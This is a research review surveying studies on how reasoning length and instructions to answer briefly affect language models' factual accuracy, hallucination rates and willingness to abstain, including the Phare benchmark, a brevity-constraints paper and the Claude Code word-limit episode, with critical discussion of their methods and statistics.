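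Rewarding the shortest correct response can make a model shorten its reasoning too much. *SmartThinker* (2026) instead estimates a target length for each question by comparing the length distribution of correct responses with that of all responses. The target is the length at which responses were most often correct. Because it comes from responses written without a length limit, it may not be the length at which a limit would reduce accuracy the least.

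Other training methods let the user choose the reasoning length. In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) put a target length in the prompt and rewarded the model for answering correctly and keeping to that length. The resulting model loses accuracy smoothly as the target gets shorter, and it outperformed the budget forcing of *s1*. A version with 1.5 billion parameters also beat GPT-4o at equal reasoning lengths. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. The developers first trained the model for about 300 steps to match the stated length, then for about 100 steps to treat it as a maximum and use less where it could.

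Arora and Zanette measured their trade-off only on mathematics, so the 30% saving does not indicate how the same training would affect answers to factual questions. Their reward also gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so training with it on closed-book questions would not discourage a model from guessing.

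## Reasoning length and the recall of facts

A model can work out a sum from the numbers in the question, but it can know a person's birthday only if it learned the date in training. Longer reasoning could still help the model recall a fact that it learned but doesn't produce straight away. It could also do harm by making the model more willing to guess. Researchers have found both effects, and which is larger depends on the model and on whether it would otherwise have declined to answer.

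### Fourteen models on closed-book questions

Zhao and colleagues ran the broadest test, giving 14 reasoning models questions from three benchmarks. They drew 800 questions from SimpleQA, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010, and 600 from FACTS Parametric, which reflects what people commonly look up ("highest hockey stadium in india"). They also used the 824 questions in FRAMES, which usually combine several facts, such as which Pink Floyd album came out in the year Picasso died.

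The researchers lengthened the reasoning using the method each model supported. They raised the effort level of five OpenAI models and Grok-3 mini. They gave the two Gemini 2.5 models between 256 and 2,048 thinking tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 between 1,024 and 4,096. For five open models, they used budget forcing, appending "Wait" to the reasoning up to 12 times. Most prompts told the model to answer only if it was sure, and the researchers used SimpleQA's grading method for all three benchmarks.

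Longer reasoning barely changed accuracy for most models. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, with almost the same accuracy on all three benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than 2 points as its reasoning nearly tripled in length. On FRAMES, where the questions require some reasoning, GPT-5 and gpt-oss-20b gained 3 to 5 points between low and medium effort and nothing more at high effort.

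The share of wrong answers changed much more. The table shows how the hallucination ratio on SimpleQA changed with more reasoning.

| Model | Change in hallucination ratio |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | up 25 points |
| GPT-5 mini | up more than 15 points |
| o3-mini | up 12 points |
| GPT-5 | up 9 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | up more than 5 points |
| Grok-3 mini | down 4.4 points |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | down more than 12 points |

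As GPT-5 mini's reasoning grew from about 300 tokens to 3,300, its wrong answers rose from 41% of all questions to more than 55%. The remaining models showed no steady trend. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B improved the most, but it still gave more wrong answers than comparable open models such as Qwen3-8B.

Only the Gemini models' accuracy kept rising, and they started from very small budgets. Both gained over 6 points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, but gained nothing more at 2,048. At 256 tokens they often failed to finish reasoning. Asked who would have been Prime Minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier, Gemini 2.5 Pro moved her birth to 1958 but reasoned no further and answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it worked out that she would have been ten in 1968 and correctly named Harold Wilson.

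### Willingness to answer

If accuracy stays the same while wrong answers rise by 25 points, the share of questions the model declines must fall by 25 points. Zhao and colleagues confirmed this for gpt-oss-20b on SimpleQA by comparing its responses to each question. Of the new errors at high effort, 95.0% were on questions the model had declined at low effort. The share was over 85% on the other two benchmarks.

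Those shares would be weak evidence alone. Every new error must come from a question that the model had previously declined or got right, and if a model gets few rare facts right, most of those questions will be ones it had declined. The totals strengthen the case because they show that the model declined less often.

The improvements also came mostly from changes in how often models declined to answer. Of the SimpleQA questions that Grok-3 mini answered incorrectly at low effort but not at high effort, it declined 93.1% at high effort and answered the rest correctly. For R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, the figure was 88.8%. More reasoning therefore made some models answer more often and others decline more often, without helping either group recall many more facts. The main exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro on FRAMES, where 71.5% of the errors that disappeared between 256 and 512 tokens became correct answers.

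The instruction to hold back doesn't fully explain the pattern, since GPT-5 mini never received it and still declined to answer less often as it reasoned more. When the researchers removed the instruction for other models, errors rose sharply at every reasoning level. Qwen3-8B answered more than 90% of SimpleQA questions wrongly, and o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each answered more than 70% wrongly. Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce errors without the instruction either.

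Using the tokens for separate attempts worked better. The researchers also sampled up to 15 answers to each question and took a majority vote. Compared with a single answer, this cut the hallucination ratio for all five models they tried, by about 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. Accuracy again changed little, and most of the errors removed became abstentions. This is probably because wrong guesses split the vote among many names and dates, so "I don't know" can win.

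### Do models talk themselves into wrong answers?

Zhao and colleagues suggest that long reasoning produces confirmation bias, in which a model settles on an early guess and then invents support for it. Their main example asks when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of AAAI, an association for AI research. At low reasoning effort, gpt-oss-20b considered several years and said that it didn't know. At high effort, it proposed 2005, repeatedly returned to that year, and claimed to remember the official list of fellows. The correct year is 1993, eight years before the date its reasoning gave for the first fellowships.

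Gemini 2.5 Flash made a similar error when asked the size of Jeffrey Epstein's bond in July 2006, which was $3,000. It declined to answer with 256 thinking tokens, but with 512 its reasoning summary cited CNN and *The New York Times*, which the model could not access, as confirming a figure of $2 million.

To test the idea more widely, the researchers found where the final wrong answer first appeared in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces. On SimpleQA, it appeared 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. They conclude that wrong answers appear earlier when a model reasons for longer.

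Wrong answers first appear later at high effort when their position is measured in tokens. The high-effort traces were more than eight times as long. In a low-effort trace of 100 tokens, the wrong answer would first appear at about token 46, while in a high-effort trace of 800 tokens it would first appear at about token 138 (17.2%). On FRAMES the relative position fell from 68.2% to 26.3%, but the traces grew at least threefold, so the first appearance also came later. This calculation treats averages as if they described one typical trace, and the wrong answers at the two levels come partly from different questions. Even so, the lower percentages don't show that the model commits to an answer sooner.

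The text after the wrong answer first appears grows from about 54 tokens to 662 in the same example. The wrong answer also recurs more often in the longer traces, which fits the idea that the model keeps going back to it. But a model might repeat a correct answer just as often while checking it. A stronger test would compare how often right and wrong answers recur, or insert a false candidate early in the trace and see whether the model drops it. The examples show that models sometimes invent support for an answer, but they don't show how many of the extra errors this causes.

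### An information limit

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the flat accuracy. They consider "arbitrary facts," which nobody can infer from the question or from other facts. Before anyone looks up such a fact, all m possible answers are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the right answer, A, is log₂ m bits. For a birthday among 365 dates, that is 8.51 bits.

Mutual information, written I(A; X), is the number of bits by which learning X reduces that uncertainty. Let M be the trained model, T everything it writes while reasoning, and R its final answer. Without outside sources, the text depends on the truth only through the model, and the answer depends only on the question, the text and chance. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, says that information about A can't increase along such a chain:

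I(A; R) ≤ I(A; T) ≤ I(A; M)

More reasoning makes T longer, but it can't raise I(A; M), because training has already fixed the model. Sampling many answers and voting can't raise it either, for the same reason.

Fano's inequality turns this into a limit on accuracy. Suppose someone sees the model's answer and wants to find the truth. They can first ask whether the answer is right, which settles at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with probability Pₑ, they still need at most log₂ m bits to find the right one. The uncertainty left after seeing R can't exceed the total:

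log₂ m − I(A; R) ≤ 1 + Pₑ log₂ m

Rearranging, and replacing I(A; R) with the larger I(A; M), gives:

Pₑ ≥ 1 − (I(A; M) + 1)/log₂ m

If the model has no information about a birthday, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/8.51, or 88%, however long it reasons. A random guess is actually wrong 364/365 of the time, or 99.7%. The bound is lower than the true error rate because it allows a full bit for learning whether the answer is right, but learning this about a guess that is almost certainly wrong provides only about 0.03 bits. The gap is larger when the model has partial knowledge. A model that knows the month has about 3.6 bits, so the bound requires an error rate of only 46%, but a random day within the month is wrong about 97% of the time.

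Here Pₑ counts an abstention as an error. For false answers alone, the researchers derive a second bound:

Share of false answers ≥ share answered − (I(A; M) + 1)/log₂ m

A model with no information about birthdays must get at least 38% of all birthday questions wrong if it answers half of them, and at least 88% wrong if it answers all of them. A model that lacks the facts therefore makes more errors if it is more willing to answer. The theorem doesn't imply that longer reasoning makes a model more willing to answer.

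*The Cost of Compression* (2026) derives a related lower bound on the errors a model makes because its memory is limited. The bound is lower when one stored fact answers several questions, and when the model is allowed to decline some questions and use its memory for the others.

I(A; M) includes all the information about the fact in the model's weights, even if no direct question brings it out. The theorem therefore allows a model to hold all 8.51 bits of a birthday, fail to produce the date without reasoning, and succeed with reasoning. The bound explains flat accuracy only for facts that are missing or barely present in the weights, so those facts have to be identified separately.

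### Stored facts that are hard to reach

The same study contains evidence that models store facts they can't produce immediately. Zhao and colleagues compared models with reasoning off (nearly off for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) and with reasoning set to low. The table gives the SimpleQA results, and its last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Right among attempts |
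|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 74% |
| GPT-5 mini | minimal | 15.0% | 82.4% | 15% |
| GPT-5 mini | low | 22.1% | 40.6% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 256 tokens | 22.4% | 48.1% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1,024 tokens | 25.9% | 46.3% | 36% |
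| Qwen3-8B | off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | on | 3.3% | 30.0% | 10% |

With an average of only 477 reasoning tokens, GPT-5 gave twice as many right answers and fewer wrong ones than it did without reasoning. A tenfold increase beyond that left its F-score at about 52%. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got many more questions right with reasoning, but mainly because it attempted more of them, and its success rate on those attempts stayed nearly the same. Qwen3-8B recalled no additional facts and declined to answer more often. Turning reasoning off for GPT-5 would therefore lose many facts, but reducing it from high to low would lose few.

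In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts a model has not stored from facts it has stored but cannot recall. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and checked whether it could supply what came next without reasoning. To see whether it could recall the fact, they asked four questions without the passage, two of them in reverse. For example, the reverse of "Where did Oasis play their first gig?" is "Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club?" The model had to answer all four correctly more than half the time.

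By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of all the facts without reasoning, and 11% to 12% with it. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were stored but not directly recalled, compared with 5% to 20% of those that were not stored. For Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning added 20.1 points on facts from rarely visited pages and 11.3 points on facts from popular ones.

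The storage test may count some facts as stored when they aren't, because the passage might help a model infer the answer, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Developers are also likely to use Wikipedia in training. The scores leave out abstentions, so the study can't show whether reasoning also turned some abstentions into errors.

Other work has also found that many errors aren't due to simple ignorance. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested a Claude model on questions with a right candidate and a tempting wrong one. It also asked the model separately about the fact that ruled out the wrong candidate and about whether the right one fitted. In 61% of its errors, the model had answered both separate questions correctly.

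### How reasoning brings facts back

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning helps models recall facts. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B each question up to 100 times, with reasoning on and off, and measured pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Reasoning raised pass@k for every model and nearly doubled it in some cases. Breaking a question into steps is not the main explanation for the improvement, because about 90% of the SimpleQA questions they used need only one fact, and the more complex ones didn't clearly benefit more.

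Pass@k is lenient because one correct answer in 100 counts as a success, even if the other 99 are wrong. A user normally sees only one answer. But accuracy on single answers also rose, and Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made models more consistently right, which more varied guessing wouldn't do.

Part of the benefit came from the extra computation alone. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think," repeated to the length of the original reasoning. Single-answer accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simple questions built from templates. One copy of the sentence helped less. On SimpleQA, pass@k improved until the filler reached about 2,048 tokens, then declined.

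The content of the reasoning also helped. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model gave the wrong name without reasoning but the right one when it reasoned by listing the kings in order. The researchers extracted the facts from such reasoning traces, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and supplied the rest to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k, whereas meaningless text of similar length recovered much less. Related facts seem to help the model recall the answer.

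Because the model supplies these facts itself, some are false. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of traces containing only correct facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions probably produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared traces for the same question. They didn't test the effect of inserting false facts, so a false fact may be a sign of weak knowledge as well as a cause of the wrong answer. In a simulation, keeping only traces in which every fact passed a web search check raised accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%.

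Training can improve this kind of recall, but perhaps not much for obscure facts. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, Ma and Hewitt (2026) rewarded a model for correct answers to trivia questions. The model improved by 9.9% on the benchmark used in training but by only 0.6% on SimpleQA.

### Reasoning with search

A model needs an outside source for a fact it hasn't learned. Zhao and colleagues tested GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, each combining several obscure clues. One asks for the film discussed in a 2023 article whose author shares a name with the winner of an architecture medal.

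With a search tool, more reasoning effort raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, the model used nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens at higher effort for the same accuracy, and its wrong answers rose by over 10 percentage points. The gain with search is consistent with the information limit, because search results can contain information about the answer that the model lacks. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of better reasoning from that of more searching, since a model at higher effort can both reason and search more.

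### Results from newer models

The closest follow-up, *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* (Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026), reports a different result for errors. It tested five open models in Arabic and English on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, most of them obscure. The table shows the results for two of the models on the Arabic questions.

| Model and setting | Average reasoning tokens | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
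|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, low effort | 82 | 17.9% | 80.8% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, medium effort | 370 | 21.6% | 75.9% | 2.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 1,499 | 23.8% | 73.6% | 2.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning off | 0 | 8.5% | 90.3% | 1.1% |
| Gemma 4 12B, reasoning on | 1,006 | 11.9% | 87.8% | 0.3% |

Accuracy rose modestly, as the earlier results would suggest, but wrong answers fell. These models rarely declined to answer, so there were almost no abstentions that longer reasoning could turn into errors, and most new right answers replaced wrong ones. The high-effort figures are probably too favorable, because nearly half of those attempts ran out of tokens during reasoning and the table includes only questions with enough usable attempts at every setting.

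Aijaz and colleagues called a fact unknown if a model got it right in fewer than a quarter of its valid attempts, normally eight. Between 67% and 93% of the facts were unknown, depending on the model and language. On Arabic questions, gpt-oss-120b spent about twice as many reasoning tokens on unknown facts as on known ones, 412 against 210. Calderon and colleagues report that models store 95% to 98% of facts. The gap between the two results is smaller than these figures suggest because the Arabic facts are more obscure, the models are different, and no passage prompted the model, so a stored fact that it couldn't recall would also count as unknown.

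A test with invented subjects reverses the earlier finding for gpt-oss-20b. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) asks about plausible terms and names that don't exist, so any substantive answer is false. When asked for the date of an invented term, the model made something up in 55% of its responses at low effort and 31% at medium effort. For places, the figures were 73% and 44%. These rates exclude responses that never reached an answer, and at medium effort the model often ran past the token limit, which could account for some of the drop. Longer reasoning may also help a model notice that it recalls nothing about an invented term, whereas with a real person it has related facts it can use to guess.

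*HalluWorld* (2026) found that more reasoning had almost no effect on GPT-5.5's error rate, which stayed between 4.8% and 5.0% from no reasoning to high effort. But its questions are about small artificial worlds, so they don't test recall of facts learned in training.

Public figures for the strongest recent models cover only the upper effort settings. On the current edition of Artificial Analysis's knowledge benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2's accuracy was 77% at high effort, 78% at the next level and 79% at maximum. The net scores imply that wrong answers stayed at about 12% or 13% of all questions. In earlier Artificial Analysis results, GPT-5.5's accuracy rose from 56% to 57% between its two highest settings. Artificial Analysis also gave GPT-6 Astra a net score of 44 at high effort and 43 one level above. These small changes are consistent with a plateau in recall, but finding where it begins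 would require results at low effort.

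## Instructions to answer briefly

Asking for short answers made many models more likely to go along with false stories in one experiment, but made large models much more accurate in another. The two experiments used very different questions, and the second included only problems on which large models had done badly.

### Giskard's satirical questions

Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) used *Phare*, a benchmark from the French testing company Giskard, to measure how well 17 models resist made-up stories. They collected articles from satirical sites such as *The Onion* and *Le Gorafi*, and ironic or misleading forum posts, then used a language model to write serious-sounding questions about them. People reviewed the questions. The test has 876 prompts in English, French and Spanish. Of these, 446 ask for a short answer, with wordings such as "in a few words" or "in a concise manner."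 The other 430 give a neutral instruction or none.

The researchers deliberately left out reasoning models, so the models they tested had no separate trace in which to question a premise before answering.

Three language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, judged every answer by majority vote. Their instructions cover two kinds of question. Some questions rest on an invented premise, such as one asking for the name of the first dog to become US president. An answer to these passes if it denies the event, says that the model doesn't know of it, or makes clear that the question is a joke. Other questions are reasonable but come from an article that gives a satirical answer, such as that yoga is the second most common cause of death in the United States. For these, any answer except the satirical one passes, even if it is wrong. The score therefore measures resistance to particular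 false stories, and a model that always replied "I don't know" would score 100%.

Instructions to answer briefly significantly lowered the scores of 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. The paper's appendix gives a p-value for each model, which is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. A smaller p-value is stronger evidence of an effect.

| p-value, adjusted for the number of tests | Models |
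|---|---|
| Below 0.001 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 2, Mistral Large, Mistral Small 3.1 |
| 0.001 to 0.05 | DeepSeek V3 (0324 version), GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Llama 4 Maverick |
| Above 0.05 (not significant) | DeepSeek V3 (original version), Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 Max |

The news report *More concise chatbot responses tied to increase in hallucinations, study finds* says that Gemini 1.5 Pro's score fell from 84% to 64% and GPT-4o's from 74% to 63%. The 20% drop is therefore in percentage points, and Gemini's failures more than doubled, from 16% to 36% of answers.

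The six models in the last row may also have become less reliable. With about 440 answers in each group, a model that normally passes three quarters of the questions would have to drop by about six percentage points for the result to be significant. The difference between the two DeepSeek versions, with p-values of 0.015 and 0.15, could easily be due to chance.

The effect seems to be more than a tendency to agree with the user. In a separate test, Le Jeune and colleagues presented false or controversial claims in either a hesitant or a confident tone. The confident tone made 10 of the 17 models significantly worse at rejecting the claims. None of the three Claude models were among them, though they were among the models with the clearest response to brevity instructions. Qwen 2.5 Max responded clearly to tone but not to brevity instructions.

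*Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025), Giskard's blog post about the results, describes them more broadly, reporting that concise instructions reduced "factual reliability" and that models "consistently prioritize brevity over accuracy." But Gemini 1.5 Pro still passed 64% of the questions with concise instructions. The published comparison covers only the satirical questions, so it doesn't show that brevity makes a model worse at giving, say, the year of a treaty.

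### Checking the judges

A model that judges answers may prefer long ones. Hu, Song and colleagues, in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, describe a notable bias toward longer responses when language models choose the better of two answers. Phare's judges instead assessed one answer at a time against a fixed rule that accepts a bare denial. They could still have been harsher on short answers, for example by reading a curt reply as acceptance of the premise.

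To check this, Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed the verdicts on 50 answers written with concise instructions and 50 written without them. They found three mistakes in each group, all of the same kind, and concluded that the error rates didn't differ significantly.

That is reassuring, but the check is small. Three mistakes in 50 is an error rate of 6%, and the 95% interval for the difference between the two groups extends about 10 points in either direction. The judges are therefore unlikely to have caused all of Gemini 1.5 Pro's 20-point drop, but they could still have caused half of it, or most of GPT-4o's 11-point drop. At the same error rate, ruling out a difference of more than three points would take about 480 answers per group, more than the whole test contains.

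### Does a correction need more words?

Dora suggests that instructions to be concise do harm because a good rebuttal usually takes longer than a false answer. To correct a false premise, a model has to point it out, explain the mistake and supply the right information. A model told to be brief must either invent a short answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question.

One of Phare's questions asks which country would send elite units to protect French institutions if the party Rassemblement National won an election. No country had such a plan. The table shows how the judges' instructions apply to four invented replies.

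| Reply | Words | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Italy." | 1 | Fail |
| "None." | 1 | Pass |
| "No country has such a plan." | 6 | Pass |
| "Italy, under a secret agreement with President Macron." | 8 | Fail |

A correction can be as short as the shortest false answer, and a six-word denial would satisfy most people who asked for brevity. A fuller reply, "No country has such a plan. The story comes from a satirical website," takes only 13 words, so lack of space can't explain why a model would name Italy. More space doesn't guarantee a correction either. Phare's example of a failed answer to this question is long, cites *Le Monde*, and describes a confidential pact between the French and Italian leaders.

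Dora's explanation may work better for claims that need an argument to refute, such as a popular medical myth. But Phare's judges didn't require an argument, so a model could have passed without giving one.

A request for a few words may instead change the kind of answer the model is likely to give. Short answers to "which country" questions are usually names, so the instruction may make "Italy" a more likely first token than "No." Once the model has written "Italy," the rest of the answer has to fit it. Alternatively, the model may need to write something before it can detect the problem. An answer that begins by describing the political situation in France gives the model a chance to detect that it has no information about such a plan, which a one-word answer doesn't.

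Two further experiments could help separate these explanations. The first would ask for a few words but add that "false premise" is an acceptable answer. If the drop disappeared, the models had detected the false premise and only needed a prompt that allowed that answer. The second would let the model answer at any length and then have it shorten its answer. If the shortened answer kept the correction, the harm would come from the lack of room to work before answering, not from the length of the final answer.

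Phare's published result combines the false-premise questions with satirical questions that have a reasonable premise. A short wrong answer to a reasonable-premise question passes, so brevity is less likely to lower the score on those questions. If brevity lowered scores only on false-premise questions, and these made up half the total, an overall drop of 20 points would mean a drop of 40 points on the false-premise questions.

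### Phare's second version

A reasoning model might avoid the problem by examining the question's premise in its trace before giving a short reply. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) announced results for reasoning models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Giskard kept its earlier method, but the announcement doesn't compare concise and neutral instructions, so it doesn't show whether reasoning reduces the effect.

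Berenstein found that reasoning models were better than non-reasoning models at rejecting false claims that a user stated outright, but had no statistical advantage when the falsehood was a premise hidden in a leading question. A model may therefore have plenty of room to question a premise and still not do so. This weakens the idea that most failures on such questions happen because the model didn't write out its reasoning, though it doesn't show what happens when the same reasoning model has to shorten its answer. Berenstein also cautions that the differences between the two groups may come from changes in training rather than from reasoning itself.

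### Hakim's 115 problems

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) appears to reach the opposite result. Hakim first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters were more accurate on average than models with at least about 70 billion. The smaller models led by an average of 28.4 points on those problems.

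Hakim then tested three small and four large models on the 115 problems with three kinds of prompt. The standard prompt set no limit, the brief prompt asked for fewer than 50 words in mathematics and 10 in reading comprehension, and the direct prompt asked for only the final answer. With the brief prompt, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell 3.1 points from 84.4%. The large models' median response shrank from 197 tokens to 78.

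The results varied between benchmarks. A negative number in the last column means that the large models had moved ahead.

| Benchmark | Problems selected | Small models' lead, standard prompt | Small models' lead, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 28 of 300 | 71.4 points | 18.8 points |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 29 of 300 | 56.0 points | 21.6 points |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) | 34 of 300 | 23.5 points | 24.3 points |
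| MMLU-STEM (science and mathematics) | 11 of 285 | 27.3 points | −15.9 points |
| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 13 of 300 | 13.1 points | −7.7 points |

Hakim argues that large models write too much and introduce mistakes as they elaborate, and that short answers reveal abilities that ordinary prompts hide. The two reversals in the table are the main evidence for hidden ability, but they are based on only 24 problems. The large models' final lead of 7.7 points on GSM8K is a difference of one problem out of 13.

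Hakim's own classification of errors doesn't fit the explanation well. If elaboration caused the errors, the brief prompt should have helped most where elaboration was most common. But in a hand-checked sample of 100 wrong answers from large models, long faulty reasoning accounted for 82% of the failures on BoolQ, where the brief prompt didn't narrow the gap, and only 43% on ARC-Easy and 41% on CommonsenseQA, where the gap narrowed by 53 and 34 points. The samples are small, and Hakim suggests that BoolQ is different because a model needs some elaboration to connect sentences from a passage.

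The scoring may have contributed too. Small models led by 71.4 points on ARC-Easy, so the large models got at most 28.6% right, which is close to guessing among four options. A program extracted each answer from the model's text, and it had more chances to pick the wrong option from a long response. The brief prompt could therefore have raised scores by making answers easier to find, even if the answers were no better.

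### Selected and unselected problems

The larger problem is that Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models did worse on them. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong. A second prompt also produces 100 errors, but only 60 are on the same questions. Someone who tested the second prompt only on the original 100 failures would see accuracy rise from 0% to 40%. On the other 900 questions, 40 right answers would have become wrong, so overall accuracy would still be 90%.

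Models make different errors when the wording of a prompt changes. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) identified facts that a model consistently got right when asked directly, then asked the same questions using other prompts with the same meaning. The model could answer these prompts wrongly even though it knew the facts. A new prompt should also correct some of the errors made under the old one.

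Running the standard prompt again doesn't solve this. Hakim set the models to pick the most probable token each time, so repeating a prompt largely reproduces the errors that led to a problem's selection. The four large models scored 40.2% with the standard prompt in the second experiment, close to the 41.5% average for all large models in the first.

Some of the gain may still be real. The small models had been selected for doing well on these problems, so chance should have lowered their scores under a new prompt. They lost only 3.1 points, and a larger loss would be likely if the new wording had merely changed which problems the models got wrong. However, the small models' responses were already shorter, averaging 127 tokens against 202, so the brief prompt may have changed them less. Hakim calls the reduction in the gap an upper bound for a different reason, namely that the choice of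 large models partly favored those most prone to writing too much.

A better control would test the same problems with a third prompt that changed the wording without asking for brevity. If accuracy rose by 15 points with that prompt and 26 with the brief one, about 11 points of the gain could be due to brevity. Hakim could also have selected problems using half of the large models and tested the brief prompt on the other half, which would remove errors specific to the first group.

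The most useful test would run both prompts on all 1,485 problems. Even if the full 26.3-point gain is real, it applies to only 7.7% of the problems, so it would raise the large models' overall accuracy by about 2 points if nothing else changed. A 2.2-point loss on the other 1,370 problems would cancel it.

Such a loss is plausible when a problem has to be worked out in steps. Both groups of models became less accurate when Hakim asked for only a final answer, which fits Ariel and colleagues' finding that forcing a bare answer lowers accuracy. A model can fit a few steps of arithmetic into 50 words but can't write out any if it must give a single number. A test on unselected problems might therefore show that moderate brevity makes little difference to accuracy on average and that answer-only prompts reduce it, but Hakim's results can't establish either.

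Hakim's results don't contradict Phare's. Each of Hakim's problems has a right answer that fits in a few words, often one of several listed options, so a short reply leaves out only the working. When a question has a false premise, a short answer of the expected kind is wrong because it accepts the premise.

### Word limits in Claude Code

A brevity instruction can also reduce quality in ways that its developer's tests miss, as Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes. On April 16, 2026, the company added word limits to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming tool, because the new Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy. The limits were 25 words for text between tool calls (the model's requests to run a program or read a file) and 100 words for final responses unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss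 of quality. After users complained, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the limits on April 20. The company had also lowered the default reasoning effort in March and introduced a bug that deleted earlier reasoning, so the complaints are weak evidence about the effect of the word limits. The evidence is from coding, where notes between steps may help the model keep track of a long task, and it includes no estimate for factual questions.

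### Ordinary factual and medical questions

When a closed-book question has a single short answer, an instruction to be brief may remove little from the response. It could even improve the grade by cutting a mistaken addition, such as van Dijk in the SimpleQA example, or the errors that accumulate in long answers.

But answering briefly can also keep a model from recalling a fact that it would otherwise recall. In Gekhman and colleagues' example of the kings of Nepal, a reasoning model can list the kings in its reasoning trace and still give a one-word answer. A model without a trace would have to list them in the visible answer, which it can't do if asked for one word.

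Medical questions often have a short answer that is right for most people and wrong for some. The general answer to "Is aspirin safe for children?" is "No", but doctors do prescribe it for a few childhood conditions. A grader using "No" as the reference answer would mark a one-word reply as fully correct, but one looking for the exception would mark it down. One-word answers also leave out any doubt, so a reader can't tell a confident "No" from a guess.

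Phare already contains much of what a test on ordinary facts would need. Besides the satirical questions, its public data include 679 factual prompts based on Wikipedia and news articles, and Giskard designed its concise and neutral instructions for both sets. The judges compare each factual answer with a reference answer, so the score would measure correctness instead of resistance to a particular false story. But they mark every answer as correct or incorrect, which would hide a change from "I don't know" to a false answer. An evaluator would need to add a separate grade for abstentions.

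For reasoning models, the evaluator would also have to hold reasoning effort fixed while varying answer length. OpenAI's separate verbosity and effort settings make this possible in principle, but the evaluator should still count reasoning tokens, because a request for a short answer might also shorten the reasoning. The prompts should include no limit, a one-sentence limit, and a one-word limit. The one-word prompt should say that "unknown" is an acceptable answer. Otherwise, the evaluator can't tell whether a model guessed because it had no option to abstain or would have guessed anyway.

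## Factual errors in longer answers

An open request, such as "Tell me a bio of Harrison Ford," has no single right answer, and the reply's length affects both how many claims it contains and how reliable they are. When researchers asked GPT-4o for longer descriptions, the numbers of correct and wrong claims both rose several times over, and factual precision (the share of claims that are correct) fell by a few percentage points.

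### Checking an answer claim by claim

Evaluators can measure an answer's factual precision by splitting it into short statements that each make one claim and checking each against evidence. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to biographies of 183 people, with Wikipedia as the evidence. Whole sentences were too coarse to check as units because ChatGPT's averaged 4.4 claims each, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims. Human checkers found support for 58% of ChatGPT's claims. Human checking cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version.

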